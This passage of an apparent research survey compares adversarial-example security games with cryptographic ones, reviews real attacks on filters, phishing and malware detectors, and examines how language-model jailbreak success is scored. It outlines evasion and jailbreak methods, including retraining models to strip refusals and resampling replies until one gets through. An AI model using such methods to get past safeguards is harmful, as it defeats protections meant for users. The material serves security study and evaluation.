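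They show that such classifiers exist by attaching a digital signature to each input. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and nobody can efficiently sign a new message without the private key. Each input in the task they construct consists of the original data, a short signature on it, and the public key, stored in an error-correcting code. The classifier abstains unless the signature is valid.

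An attacker who changes the data needs a new signature and can't efficiently forge one. Replacing the public key would avoid this problem, but the error-correcting code spreads the key over so many bits that the attacker can't change enough of them within the budget. An attacker with unlimited computing power could forge the short signature by trying every possibility. The task is therefore secure against efficient attackers even when small adversarial changes exist for most inputs.

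This construction separates the existence of adversarial examples from the ability to find them, a possibility that the theorems about concentrated spaces had left open. But it relies on the limit on how much an attacker can change an input. Every input comes with its own freshly generated keys, so someone who composes an input from scratch, such as a spammer, can generate a key pair and sign the input properly. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can help with practical tasks such as image classification.

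### The norm-ball game and the encryption game compared

Most defence papers don't include a formal game, but Carlini and colleagues ask them to supply much of the same information in prose. They say a paper should state its threat model and justify any Lp limit. If the paper claims to improve security, the threat model should realistically describe some attacker. A paper on a randomised defence should also specify what the attacker knows about the randomness.

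The guide also recommends counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools the first four of ten images and another fools the next four. Accuracy is 60% against each attack, but an attacker who can use either one fools eight images, so the paper should report 20%. The guide also recommends extending the curve of attack success against budget until the attack always works. If it never does, the attack is probably faulty. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can satisfy the whole checklist and still be ineffective, because robustness is a negative goal, meaning that the defender has to show that no attack works.

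A white-box norm-ball game that follows this advice shares some parts of the encryption game and lacks others.

| Part | Encryption game | Norm-ball game |
|---|---|---|
| Winning condition | Guess which message the challenger encrypted | Find x′ in the ball with C(x′) ≠ y |
| Public algorithm | Yes, only the key is secret | Yes, including the network's parameters |
| Security parameter | Key length | None |
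| Required bound | 1/2 plus a negligible amount | None, papers report a score |
| Composition | Proofs for larger systems can build on it | No general rule |

The winning condition is as precise as the one for encryption, provided the original label is correct for every input in the ball. Publishing the network's parameters goes further than Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

The usual game has no parameter that corresponds to key length. Increasing ε makes the test stricter, but the ball eventually includes images of other classes. Increasing the number of pixels can help the attacker, since Diochnos and colleagues proved that for random bit strings, the share of bits an attacker has to change shrinks as the strings get longer. A larger network may score better, but nobody has shown that increasing its size drives the attacker's success towards zero. The systems of Shi and Garg do have such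 a parameter because they add a secret code or a signature.

A negligible bound has no meaning without a security parameter. Keeler and Smyth note that when an attacker can't win half the time by guessing, the definition usually requires the whole probability of winning to be negligible. A network that fails on a third of test images is far from meeting that standard.

The lack of composition matters because a classifier is usually part of a larger system. In cryptography, a proof that a cipher is secure can support a security proof for a method that uses it to encrypt long messages. By contrast, the robust accuracies of two classifiers don't determine the robust accuracy of a system that combines them. Suppose a website uses two image filters, each with a robust accuracy of 90%, and an attacker has to fool both with the same image. If the filters fail on different images, the attacker never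 succeeds. If the same changes to the same images fool both, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time, as often as against one filter.

### Overestimating and underestimating the attacker

These missing parts matter less than how differently the games treat real attackers. The encryption game lets the attacker choose the messages and request encryptions of anything else. A stricter version, which *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) also describes, adds an oracle that decrypts messages. Few real eavesdroppers have that much access, but cryptographers grant it because a proof of security against a strong attacker also covers every weaker one.

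The norm-ball game also overestimates some of the attacker's abilities, such as knowledge of the model and control over each pixel. But it excludes inputs that aren't close to any particular original, so a proof about the ball doesn't cover them. The freedom to submit such inputs is what matters most to a spammer or a troll.

A robustness certificate is in one way stronger than a proof about encryption, because it rules out errors within a set distance of an input however much computing power the attacker has, without relying on an unproven hardness assumption. But Garg and colleagues point out that larger changes can still fool a certified classifier while the image looks the same to people. Carlini and colleagues add that certificates usually cover a specific set of examples and prove nothing about others, so these techniques are "not provably correct in the same way" as cryptographic algorithms.

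When a security game omits an attack, cryptographers can strengthen the game, as they did by adding the decryption oracle. They can still determine whether the attacker has won, because the challenger knows which message it encrypted. Researchers on adversarial examples can't simply enlarge the set of permitted inputs, because they could then no longer rely on the original input's label to determine whether the attacker has won.

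### A human-like distinguisher

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, tried to cover all five of Gilmer and colleagues' limits on inputs in one game. They replaced the norm with a distinguisher D, which should output 1 for an adversarial input and 0 for an ordinary one. The distinguisher is "human-like" if its abilities match those of a person or of a real system people have built. In Gilmer and colleagues' example of the banned visitors, the distinguisher would represent the guards.

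The attacker has D′, a possibly imperfect copy of the defender's distinguisher D, and generates inputs until D′ accepts one. The defender then runs D on that input. If D detects the attack, the attacker loses. Otherwise, the model classifies the input, and the attacker wins if the label is wrong or, in a targeted attack, if it is the label the attacker chose.

The game specifies what the attacker knows more carefully than earlier games did. It divides this information into four categories: the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence. One item ranks above another if an efficient program can calculate the second from the first. Model parameters therefore rank above scores, and scores above labels. This ranking defines precisely when one attacker is better informed than another, which researchers need to know before they can call a result a hardness inversion.

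Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game leaves the distinguisher, D, undefined. In cryptography, the distinguisher is the attacker, and a scheme is secure only if every efficient distinguisher fails. Their game instead puts one particular distinguisher on the defender's side, so someone has to specify exactly what it can detect. When they apply the game to Mądry and colleagues' attack, D is again the L∞ ball, with the usual budgets. All the attacks in their main comparison also use L0, L2 or L∞.

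Their measure of "stealth" has a similar problem. It requires the gap between the rates at which D flags adversarial and ordinary inputs to shrink at least as fast as log(n)/n, where n is the total number of such inputs. This is much weaker than a negligible bound, and because it only limits what happens as n grows, it places no constraint on a fixed collection of images.

Choosing the distinguisher after training wouldn't help either. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (2020) concludes that small classifiers cannot be robust if someone chooses the distance measure after training.

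### A predicate for acceptable output

Villa and colleagues defined a broader game in 2026 that covers classifiers, chatbots and agents that act on a user's behalf. They describe such a system with two procedures. LEARN produces a model from data, and INFER produces a result from a prompt and its context, such as system instructions or retrieved documents. A predicate φ is true when the prompt, context and result are acceptable in combination, meaning correct, useful and harmless. The attacker wins if φ is false.

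A set of flags specifies what the attacker can do, such as see the model, query it, alter its training data or add to its context. The prompt has no norm bound. Another predicate, ψ, excludes trivial wins, such as when an attacker who controls all the training data teaches the model that elephants can fly and then asks it about elephants. If the attacker can't alter the training data, ψ excludes nothing.

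This game allows a much more realistic choice of inputs, but Villa and colleagues state that φ is "**not** implementable", so no program can run the game and determine the winner. In cryptography, by contrast, *CryptanalysisBench* uses games that a program can run to test whether language models can break ciphers. A model writes an attack program for a game of its choice, and the benchmark runs it automatically. A key-recovery attack succeeds only if its key correctly decrypts every test message.

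Garg and colleagues call a security claim falsifiable if an attacker can disprove it by winning against an efficient challenger. Claims based on their game are falsifiable when the training algorithm is efficient and an efficient program can draw the examples. A claim about φ is falsifiable only if φ is replaced with a program or a panel of judges, and the claim is then about that replacement.

The 2026 game allows a form of composition. Villa and colleagues split the requirement φ into two, φ₁ and φ₂. A generator proposes a result that should satisfy φ₂, and a filter decides whether it also satisfies φ₁. They prove that if each part is secure for its own requirement, the combination is secure for φ. This is useful to designers, but it assumes a filter that withstands attack. They describe the filter as having "a similar complexity" to the generator, so building it may be just as hard. The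 filter also returns an empty result when it rejects a proposal, and φ alone determines whether an empty result is acceptable.

Some security games for machine learning have a clear winning condition. Villa and colleagues describe one for the privacy of training data. The attacker supplies a dataset and two further items, the challenger flips a coin to decide which item to add before training, and the attacker has to work out from the model which one was added. As in encryption games, the challenger only has to compare the attacker's guess with the coin flip. A game for adversarial examples is harder to define because it has to specify what counts as an error on an input that nobody has labelled.

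### Whether 70% robustness can count as security

An encryption scheme that revealed 30% of messages would be broken, but researchers often present a robust accuracy of 70% as progress. The two percentages differ because the probability in the encryption game comes from randomness hidden from the attacker, while robust accuracy is a share of test inputs. An attacker with a copy of a deterministic classifier can find out in advance whether an attack on a given input will work.

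The 30% failure rate therefore gives a 30% chance of success only to an attacker who must use one randomly chosen input. An attacker who can search privately among many inputs will almost certainly find one that works, as in EV-CSA with a small N.

Villa and colleagues measure the attacker's advantage over a baseline, so a system doesn't have to be perfect to count as secure. If a system gives acceptable results with probability at least p without an attacker, the advantage is the attacker's probability of winning minus (1 − p). With p = 70%, an attacker who causes failures 30% of the time has an advantage of zero, and the system counts as secure. This separates the harm the attacker adds from errors that would occur anyway, but a buyer also needs to know p.

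Combining weakly protected networks can sometimes give strong protection. Suppose a system abstains unless ten networks agree, and an attack fools each network 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together about six times in a million. But ordinary networks often fail on the same altered inputs, and if all ten do so, the attacker still succeeds 30% of the time. Shi and colleagues use a hidden code to make the failures close to independent.

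Partial robustness can also deter an attacker who loses something by failing. Suppose a successful fraud earns $100 and a blocked attempt costs the fraudster an account worth $50. With a 30% chance of success, the average attempt loses $5, so a fraudster who can't test attacks beforehand has no reason to try. A fraudster with a copy of the model can test attacks privately, submit only those that work, and earn $100 from each.

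## What real attackers do, 2019 to 2026

The designer of a security game can give the attacker any powers, including ones that real attackers lack or don't use. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues judged the usual motivating examples mainly by reasoning about incentives. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear how the standard rules applied to deployed image recognisers or to models in other fields. Since 2019, researchers have collected images and web pages made by real attackers and asked companies what outsiders can do to their models.

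### Altered images in illicit advertising

In *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues searched two Chinese platforms for sexual images that advertisers had altered to get past automatic filters. The images promote pornographic apps, gambling sites and similar products. In 2018 the group downloaded about 4.04 million images, most from the discussion forum Baidu Tieba and the rest from comments on the microblogging site Sina Weibo.

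A program called Malèna found the altered images by looking for contact details and some recognisably sexual content, both of which the advertiser has to keep. It kept images that contained text or a QR code, cut out each person in them, and ran a classifier on each cut-out. It then submitted the suspicious images to four existing filters, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept those that at least one filter missed. On 500 hand-labelled images, 91% of the images Malèna flagged were altered advertisements, and it found 85% of all such advertisements in the set.

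Malèna found 4,353 altered images. The table shows how advertisers had changed them. Some images combined several techniques.

| Technique | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlays | 1.0% |

People could clearly see the distortions. Yuan and colleagues also applied some of these techniques to 250 ordinary explicit images. The weakest noise they tried had a variance of 0.083. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, that is a standard deviation of about 73 brightness levels, compared with the usual L∞ budget of 8 levels on CIFAR-10. Rotating an image by 45 degrees made it much harder for the Google and Yahoo filters to detect, but rotating it by 90 degrees made little difference.

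Of the altered images, 35.6% got past all four filters. This is not the chance that an altered image gets past them, because Malèna discarded every image that all four caught. Moderators had presumably also removed some images before the group could download them.

Yuan and colleagues then looked for high-quality images with almost invisible changes that got past all four filters, and found none. To check that Malèna could have detected such images, they made 200 using Carlini and Wagner's method. The Yahoo filter missed all 200, but Malèna caught 196. This makes the negative result more convincing, but the search excluded near-invisible attacks that fooled only one filter, and an advertiser would only need to fool the filter on one platform.

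The 4,353 images are also far from independent. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were variants of one picture. Yuan and colleagues identified 19 campaigns with more than ten images each. If these were a random sample of campaigns and none contained a near-invisible attack, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of campaigns using one would still be about 15%.

The advertisers had much more freedom than an attacker under the standard rules. They could choose a picture, distort it in many ways and post every version, but it had to stay appealing and include a working contact. A common open-source scanner could not read 595 of the 1,430 QR codes in the images, but those codes still worked in WeChat, the app that customers would use.

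The results may not apply equally elsewhere. A smaller search of about 80,000 images on Twitter found only six such advertisements, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to stricter censorship in China.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) combined industry case studies with a review of published research. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples in the narrow sense or from gradient calculations.

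A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its working detector of phishing websites, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. The researchers found that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, they found tricks that attackers had known for decades. The *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* website has screenshots of 100 pages labeled "evasive".

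The experts saw these 9,000 pages because the detector was uncertain about them, so they are not 9,000 successful attacks. The sample also leaves out pages the detector confidently accepted as legitimate. As Biggio and Roli had argued, a capable attacker would aim for that kind of confident error, so the best attacks, with or without gradients, would not have appeared in this sample.

Attackers often face more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector as having four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that send many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. An attack that fools the last model in a laboratory may therefore never reach it in practice. The detector's response also isn't immediate, so a spammer may not know which message caused it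 or whether a model was involved.

Query counts also leave out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. The third-place team's approach might be better for a criminal whose pages are taken down quickly.

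The review covered 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, of which 88 were about attacks on machine learning. Of those 88 papers, 78 considered only deep learning, and only three gave any cost in money. Papers also used the same terms for different attackers. For example, a "white-box" attacker knew the training data in some papers but only the model in others.

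Whether attackers compute gradients is a separate question from whether they stay inside a norm ball. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection about gradients by suggesting that an attacker could run a similar search with random changes, keeping the best one at each step. Evidence that attackers don't use gradients therefore doesn't rule out their finding the same errors another way. Yuan and colleagues' images are better evidence against the standard rules, because the images show which changes attackers make.

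### Access to deployed models

Surveys of practitioners can cover systems whose owners would never publish an attack. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisations worried most about poisoning, the corruption of training data, which the norm-ball game leaves out.

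Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners and received reports of both evasion and poisoning in practice. But participants seemed more concerned about ordinary security problems, such as stolen resources and poor access control. Those who considered a particular attack irrelevant often said that the way they used the model made it infeasible. Some of the reported attacks may not have been attacks, because participants tended to confuse deliberate attacks with accidental failures.

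*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a second survey, which asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could see and do. Only 4.1%, or about 11 people, described a system in which outsiders had both the model and a way to submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. In total, 34.6% described a system in which outsiders could submit inputs, with or without access to the model.

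The survey also compared the number of queries that companies allow with the number that 11 published black-box attacks need.

| Queries open to outsiders | Share of practitioners | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
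| No answer | 19.1% | – |

An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible on about 24% of these systems. Reducing the number to 100 would add only another 4.8% of them. Much of the work on making attacks more efficient therefore has little effect on how many systems they threaten, though getting well below 100 queries could matter more. Grosse and colleagues also recommend studying attacks that work without any feedback, since some systems accept inputs from outsiders but never show them the output.

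White-box testing is still useful despite these figures, because a company can misjudge who has access and a model can leak. Nearly half of the participants (48.1%) also fine-tuned models that other organisations had made, so an attacker may be able to study a model closely related to a private one. By Kerckhoffs's principle, a defence should withstand an attacker with that knowledge. But the survey suggests that white-box robust accuracy underestimates how well most of these systems would perform against outsiders today.

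The survey provides less evidence about the norm ball, because its questions covered access and not which changes an attacker could make. But 53% of participants worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 features, compared with 150,528 for ImageNet photographs at the usual size. If the features are account balances or sensor readings, there may be no picture to inspect, and "imperceptible" has no obvious meaning.

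### Malware that has to keep working

For malware, the mismatch between a norm ball and a real attack can be stated precisely. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi and colleagues (2020) distinguish the program z, which the attacker edits in the problem space, from the feature vector x = φ(z), which the detector computes and classifies. The numbers in this vector might record the permissions an app requests and the functions it calls.

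An attack in feature space picks a small change δ that makes the classifier output "benign". But the attacker then needs a program whose features are x + δ, and there may be no such program. In general φ cannot be reversed, and a real edit T usually changes other features too:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η is the side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore replace the distance limit with four constraints:

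- Available transformations: the attacker must be able to make the edit, for example by adding code to a finished app.
- Preserved semantics: the program must still do what the attacker wants.
- Plausibility: it must look like a real program to someone who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the detector must not be able to undo the attack with a simple step, such as deleting code that never runs.

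Suppose an app steals money by sending text messages to premium numbers. Removing its permission to send messages might change one yes-or-no feature, an L0 distance of 1, but would break the malware. Copying an unused calculator into it from a legitimate app might change 60 such features, an L0 distance of 60, and leave the malware working. An L0 budget of 10 would therefore allow only the edit that is useless to the attacker. L∞ can't distinguish the two edits, since both have size 1.

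Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on this principle. They took code from harmless Android apps and inserted it into malicious ones, behind a condition that is never true when the app runs but is hard for automatic analysis to recognise as false. The inserted code adds features associated with legitimate apps without changing what the malware does. In tests with about 170,000 apps, the attack evaded Drebin, a well-known detector, and a version of it hardened against attack. It took a few minutes per app on average.

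Their attacker still had complete knowledge of the detector, which few outsiders have, according to Grosse and colleagues' survey. The study is realistic about what the attacker can change but pessimistic about what the attacker knows. Carlini lists both differences for malware in *Adversarial attacks that matter*, slides for a talk about attacking real systems: attackers have almost no query access, and "Lp perturbations don't matter".

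### Advertisements, songs and public figures

Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing application in which attackers needed undetectable changes. Researchers have since proposed several candidates, and ad blocking is probably the best.

A perceptual ad blocker recognises advertisements by how they look, whereas older blockers rely on lists of web addresses and page code. Tramèr and colleagues (2019) attacked seven such detectors in *AdVersarial*. They altered advertisements, the small logos that disclose them, and other page content, with a 100% success rate. One attack used an altered picture in a Facebook post to make the blocker hide another user's post.

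Ad blocking fits the standard rules unusually well. The blocker runs on the reader's computer, so a publisher can download a copy and study it. The publisher also controls the image file, and the advertiser wants the advertisement to look as designed. Disclosure rules may prevent the publisher from removing the logo. Carlini credits ad blocking with new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model.

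Even so, the publisher prefers small changes but doesn't strictly need them. A reader who notices noise has still seen the advertisement, even if the noise makes it less attractive. The publisher can also alter the rest of the page.

Copyright detection is a weaker example of a setting where attackers need small changes. Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, built a neural network version of a well-known method for identifying songs and attacked it with gradients. The altered music also fooled two industrial systems, AudioTag and YouTube's Content ID. An uploader has to start from a particular song and wants it to sound good, so small changes are useful. But many people who listen to pirated music may put up with obvious changes, as viewers of the pirated boxing match did.

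A more recent candidate is an attack on models that answer questions about pictures. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that altered images made commercial models misidentify public figures as someone of the attacker's choice. An attacker who wants other people to trust the model's answer has a good reason to hide the change, because an obviously doctored picture could spoil the deception. But the picture only has to avoid looking suspicious, not match the original exactly to the eye, since the viewer may never have seen the original.

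The same work altered ten prohibited pictures so that models would classify them as dolls or teddy bears, and image-editing services then accepted them with high probability. The attacker is the person uploading the picture and needs to deceive only the service, so the change may be visible, but it must preserve the content that the attacker wants edited.

These cases refute a broad claim that small changes are never useful to an attacker. They do not clearly refute the narrower claim from 2018, because the attacker in each case could also use changes that a careful viewer or listener would notice. All of them are demonstrations by researchers, so they show what an attacker could do but not whether anyone has done it for gain.

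### Official definitions and missing reports

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the best-known official taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2). The 2025 edition lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive models and treats generative models separately. It still introduces adversarial examples in the narrow sense, as inputs whose class an attacker can change with a minimal perturbation. But its discussion of real-world evasion draws on face recognition, phishing and malware, where attackers have no general reason to keep their changes minimal.

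As late as May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, cited Apruzzese and colleagues for the statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector. The paper repeats the earlier finding without a new search of incident records. It also uses the finding to argue that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring too little benefit for the resources they need, which supports its own less resource-intensive proposal.

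The lack of reports is weak evidence, because a successful evasion often leaves nothing to report. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studied phishing messages at five companies over ten months. Every message had passed all the security layers in place and was collected only because a recipient reported it, so messages that also fooled their recipients are missing. This bias is worse for near-invisible changes to images, since a person who looks at the picture sees nothing odd.

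It is also unclear how often companies would notice an attack. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to estimate this on a scale from 1 to 100, but the answers centred on 50 and spread so widely that the researchers left them out of the analysis. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that attackers may be computing gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and call for forensic methods to determine how an input was made.

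## Language models and unlimited inputs, 2023 to 2026

People who attack image filters and malware detectors seldom need to keep their changes small, but researchers could still impose that limit in a test. Most research on language models has dropped the limit. A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, reads text and writes text in reply. Developers train it to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making explosives. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway.

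The norm ball suited image classifiers because whether an answer is wrong depends on the input. If an attacker swaps a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the answer is correct, so the rules have to keep the attacker close to the cat picture. Bomb-making instructions from a language model, however, are harmful whatever prompt produced them. Rando and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks have no meaningful bound of this kind. There is no original input to stay near or take a label from. In Gilmer and colleagues' classification, the attacker resembles the thief with a stolen phone, who can use any input that works. Someone has to judge each output, whereas judges in the bird-or-bicycle contest would have had to label each input.

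### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

At the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Rando and colleagues argued that the problem of attacks on language models is harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problems, which researchers had not solved either. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, had defended the norm ball in 2019 as a limited but precise rule.

A successful attack on a language model is hard to define because developers want the model to be harmless, and harmlessness has no formal definition. Counting any harmful output as a success also admits trivial attacks, such as typing out harmful text and asking the model to repeat it. Such an attack teaches the attacker nothing and reveals no new weakness. Cryptographers dealt with a similar problem by forbidding an attacker who can request decryptions from submitting the challenge ciphertext itself. A comparable rule for language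 models would have to state how much of the answer a prompt may already contain. Villa and colleagues' 2026 game leaves such questions to a predicate that determines which outputs are acceptable, and no program can compute that predicate.

The attacker may also be able to change the model. Someone who downloads a language model may retrain it to remove its refusals and still find its answers useful, whereas retraining an image classifier would have been a trivial way to make it inaccurate. Some researchers therefore try to build language models that resist retraining, which means defending against changes to both the input and the parameters.

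Rando and colleagues point out that an attack on an image can follow the gradient of a loss. There is no such formula for harm, so automated attacks on language models optimise a substitute, and text changes in discrete steps that gradient methods work poorly on. People still find stronger attacks than programs do. A defender therefore can't run a standard search and treat the result as close to the worst case, as Mądry and colleagues did for perturbations inside a norm ball. Most defences involve training on known attacks or adding filters, and nobody can quantify the security these provide in a well-defined way.

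Evaluation has to cover usefulness as well as safety, because a model that refuses every request would score as perfectly safe. A classifier with a similarly useless defence would have low test accuracy, but no single test measures the usefulness of a general-purpose model. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

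Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views:

- The field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones. This is one of the two courses Gilmer and colleagues had recommended. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real weakness can be valuable even when nobody can define the harm exactly. They ask papers with scientific aims to study precise sub-problems instead.
- Preventing jailbreaks is easier, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs. An image classifier must say "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, including a series of answers that each look harmless.
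- Several layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough. They agree that such layers protect users, but warn that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.
- Newer models are already harder to attack. They grant that this may be generally true, but distinguish fewer failures on average from security in the worst case, where they see little improvement.

The second view is right about the goal, but checking whether that goal has been met is harder than the view assumes. The fourth view is a more serious challenge to the paper, whose full title says that the field "is not making any progress". The paper's argument supports the weaker claim that researchers cannot reliably measure their progress.

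### Scoring the answers

Attack papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which the attack obtained an answer that counts as harmful. Early studies searched each reply for phrases such as "I cannot help with that" and counted every reply without one as a success. This rule is precise and easy to apply, but it also counts nonsense as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 43% on GPT-4. The replies were generally vacuous or incoherent, and the full answers to a request about explosives contained nothing anyone could act on.

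Their alternative, StrongREJECT, measures how useful the answer would be to the attacker. It has 313 forbidden requests, chosen so that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour and a grader could check the facts. A language model acts as judge. It decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

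(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2.

If a reply does not refuse and is rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness, its score is (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that does not refuse but gets the lowest rating on both.

Souly and colleagues compared automated scorers with people on 1,361 replies, taking the median score from five paid raters as correct. The replies came from four models and 17 jailbreaks. One model had been trained to remove its safeguards, because few jailbreaks worked on the other three. In the table, a positive average error means that the scorer overestimates success. The last column shows how closely the scorer's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matches the raters' ranking, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

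| Scorer | Average error | Mean absolute error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Scoring jailbreaks by checking for refusal phrases not only exaggerated their success but also tended to rank them in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues found a reason when they applied 37 jailbreaks to a model without safeguards, which would have answered anyway. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make this model's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions. A scorer that checks only for refusals therefore credits an attack for getting the model to answer, without accounting for how much the attack worsens the answer.

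StrongREJECT could still give full marks to a reply that the model copied from an answer supplied by the attacker, because its judge receives the forbidden request and the reply but not the attacker's prompt.

### Different scores for the same answers

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) collected 250 replies from each of seven small models and scored each one in two ways. One scorer looked for refusal phrases and also treated very short replies as refusals. The other was a language model that sorted replies into harmful, partly harmful, refusing and confused. The table shows three of the models.

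| Model | Success by refusal phrases | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Llama-3.1 looks far weaker than the older Llama-3 under the first scorer, which uses a list of refusal phrases, but about equal to it under the second, a judge model. Much of the difference arose because the list contained only straight apostrophes, while at least 49 of Llama-3.1's 102 supposed failures were refusals written with curly ones. Neither scorer had been checked properly against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge model did. The choice of scorer can therefore change a result substantially, but this comparison does not establish which figure is right.

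The choice of scoring method can also change how attacks rank. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 requests each. One attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when scored by checking for refusal phrases, 62.7% when scored by a trained classifier, and 2.7% when scored by a judge model using StrongREJECT's instructions. It ranked first of the eight by the first two methods and last by the third. In a sample of 50 replies from one model, 31 only restated the request in English. The scoring methods also differed in which of several replies to the same request was selected, which may explain some of the gap.

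### How reliable the judges are

Judge models are better than phrase lists, but two studies that compared them with human labels seem to conflict. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, labelled 2,000 replies by hand and found that the HarmBench classifier agreed with their labels 92% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human-labelled replies and found that four judges, including the HarmBench classifier, did little better than chance. On replies to unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another.

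Sampling probably explains much of the conflict. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 replies are plain refusals and the other 100 are hard to judge. A judge that labels all the refusals and 55 of the hard cases correctly is 95.5% accurate overall but 55% accurate on the hard cases. Accuracy on the hard cases matters more for an attack success rate, because those are where a judge is likely to report a false success.

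The human raters also used different criteria. Boreiko and colleagues required a reply to be harmful and relevant to the request. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, raters looked for willingness to comply, so malicious code that would not run could count as harmful. StrongREJECT judged replies by the help they gave an attacker. Even people who agree on a criterion may lack the knowledge to apply it. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts have trouble telling whether bomb-making instructions would work.

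False positives accumulate when an attacker gets many tries, because researchers usually count a request as answered if a classifier flags any one reply as harmful. Boreiko and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged 4% of harmless replies. If those errors were independent, 100 harmless replies to one request would produce at least one false positive with probability 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first, and multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirm are harmful.

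Sampling more replies also produces more real failures. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered forbidden requests to Llama 2, an older open model. With one reply per request, none succeeded by any of their three scoring methods. With 100 replies per request, at an ordinary randomness setting, the success rate was 100% when scored by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the judge model. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the rate at about 42%. This resembles the test set attack on image classifiers, except that the attacker can keep submitting the same input.

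The number of tries can therefore decide which attack looks stronger. In another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack had a success rate of 64% and a second had 32%. When they allowed each attack at most five replies per request, the rates were 16% for the first and 66% for the second, although they had also changed how the first one searched. They recommend plotting success against the number of tries, as Biggio and colleagues plotted a classifier's performance against the strength of the attack.

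### A budget for unlikely text

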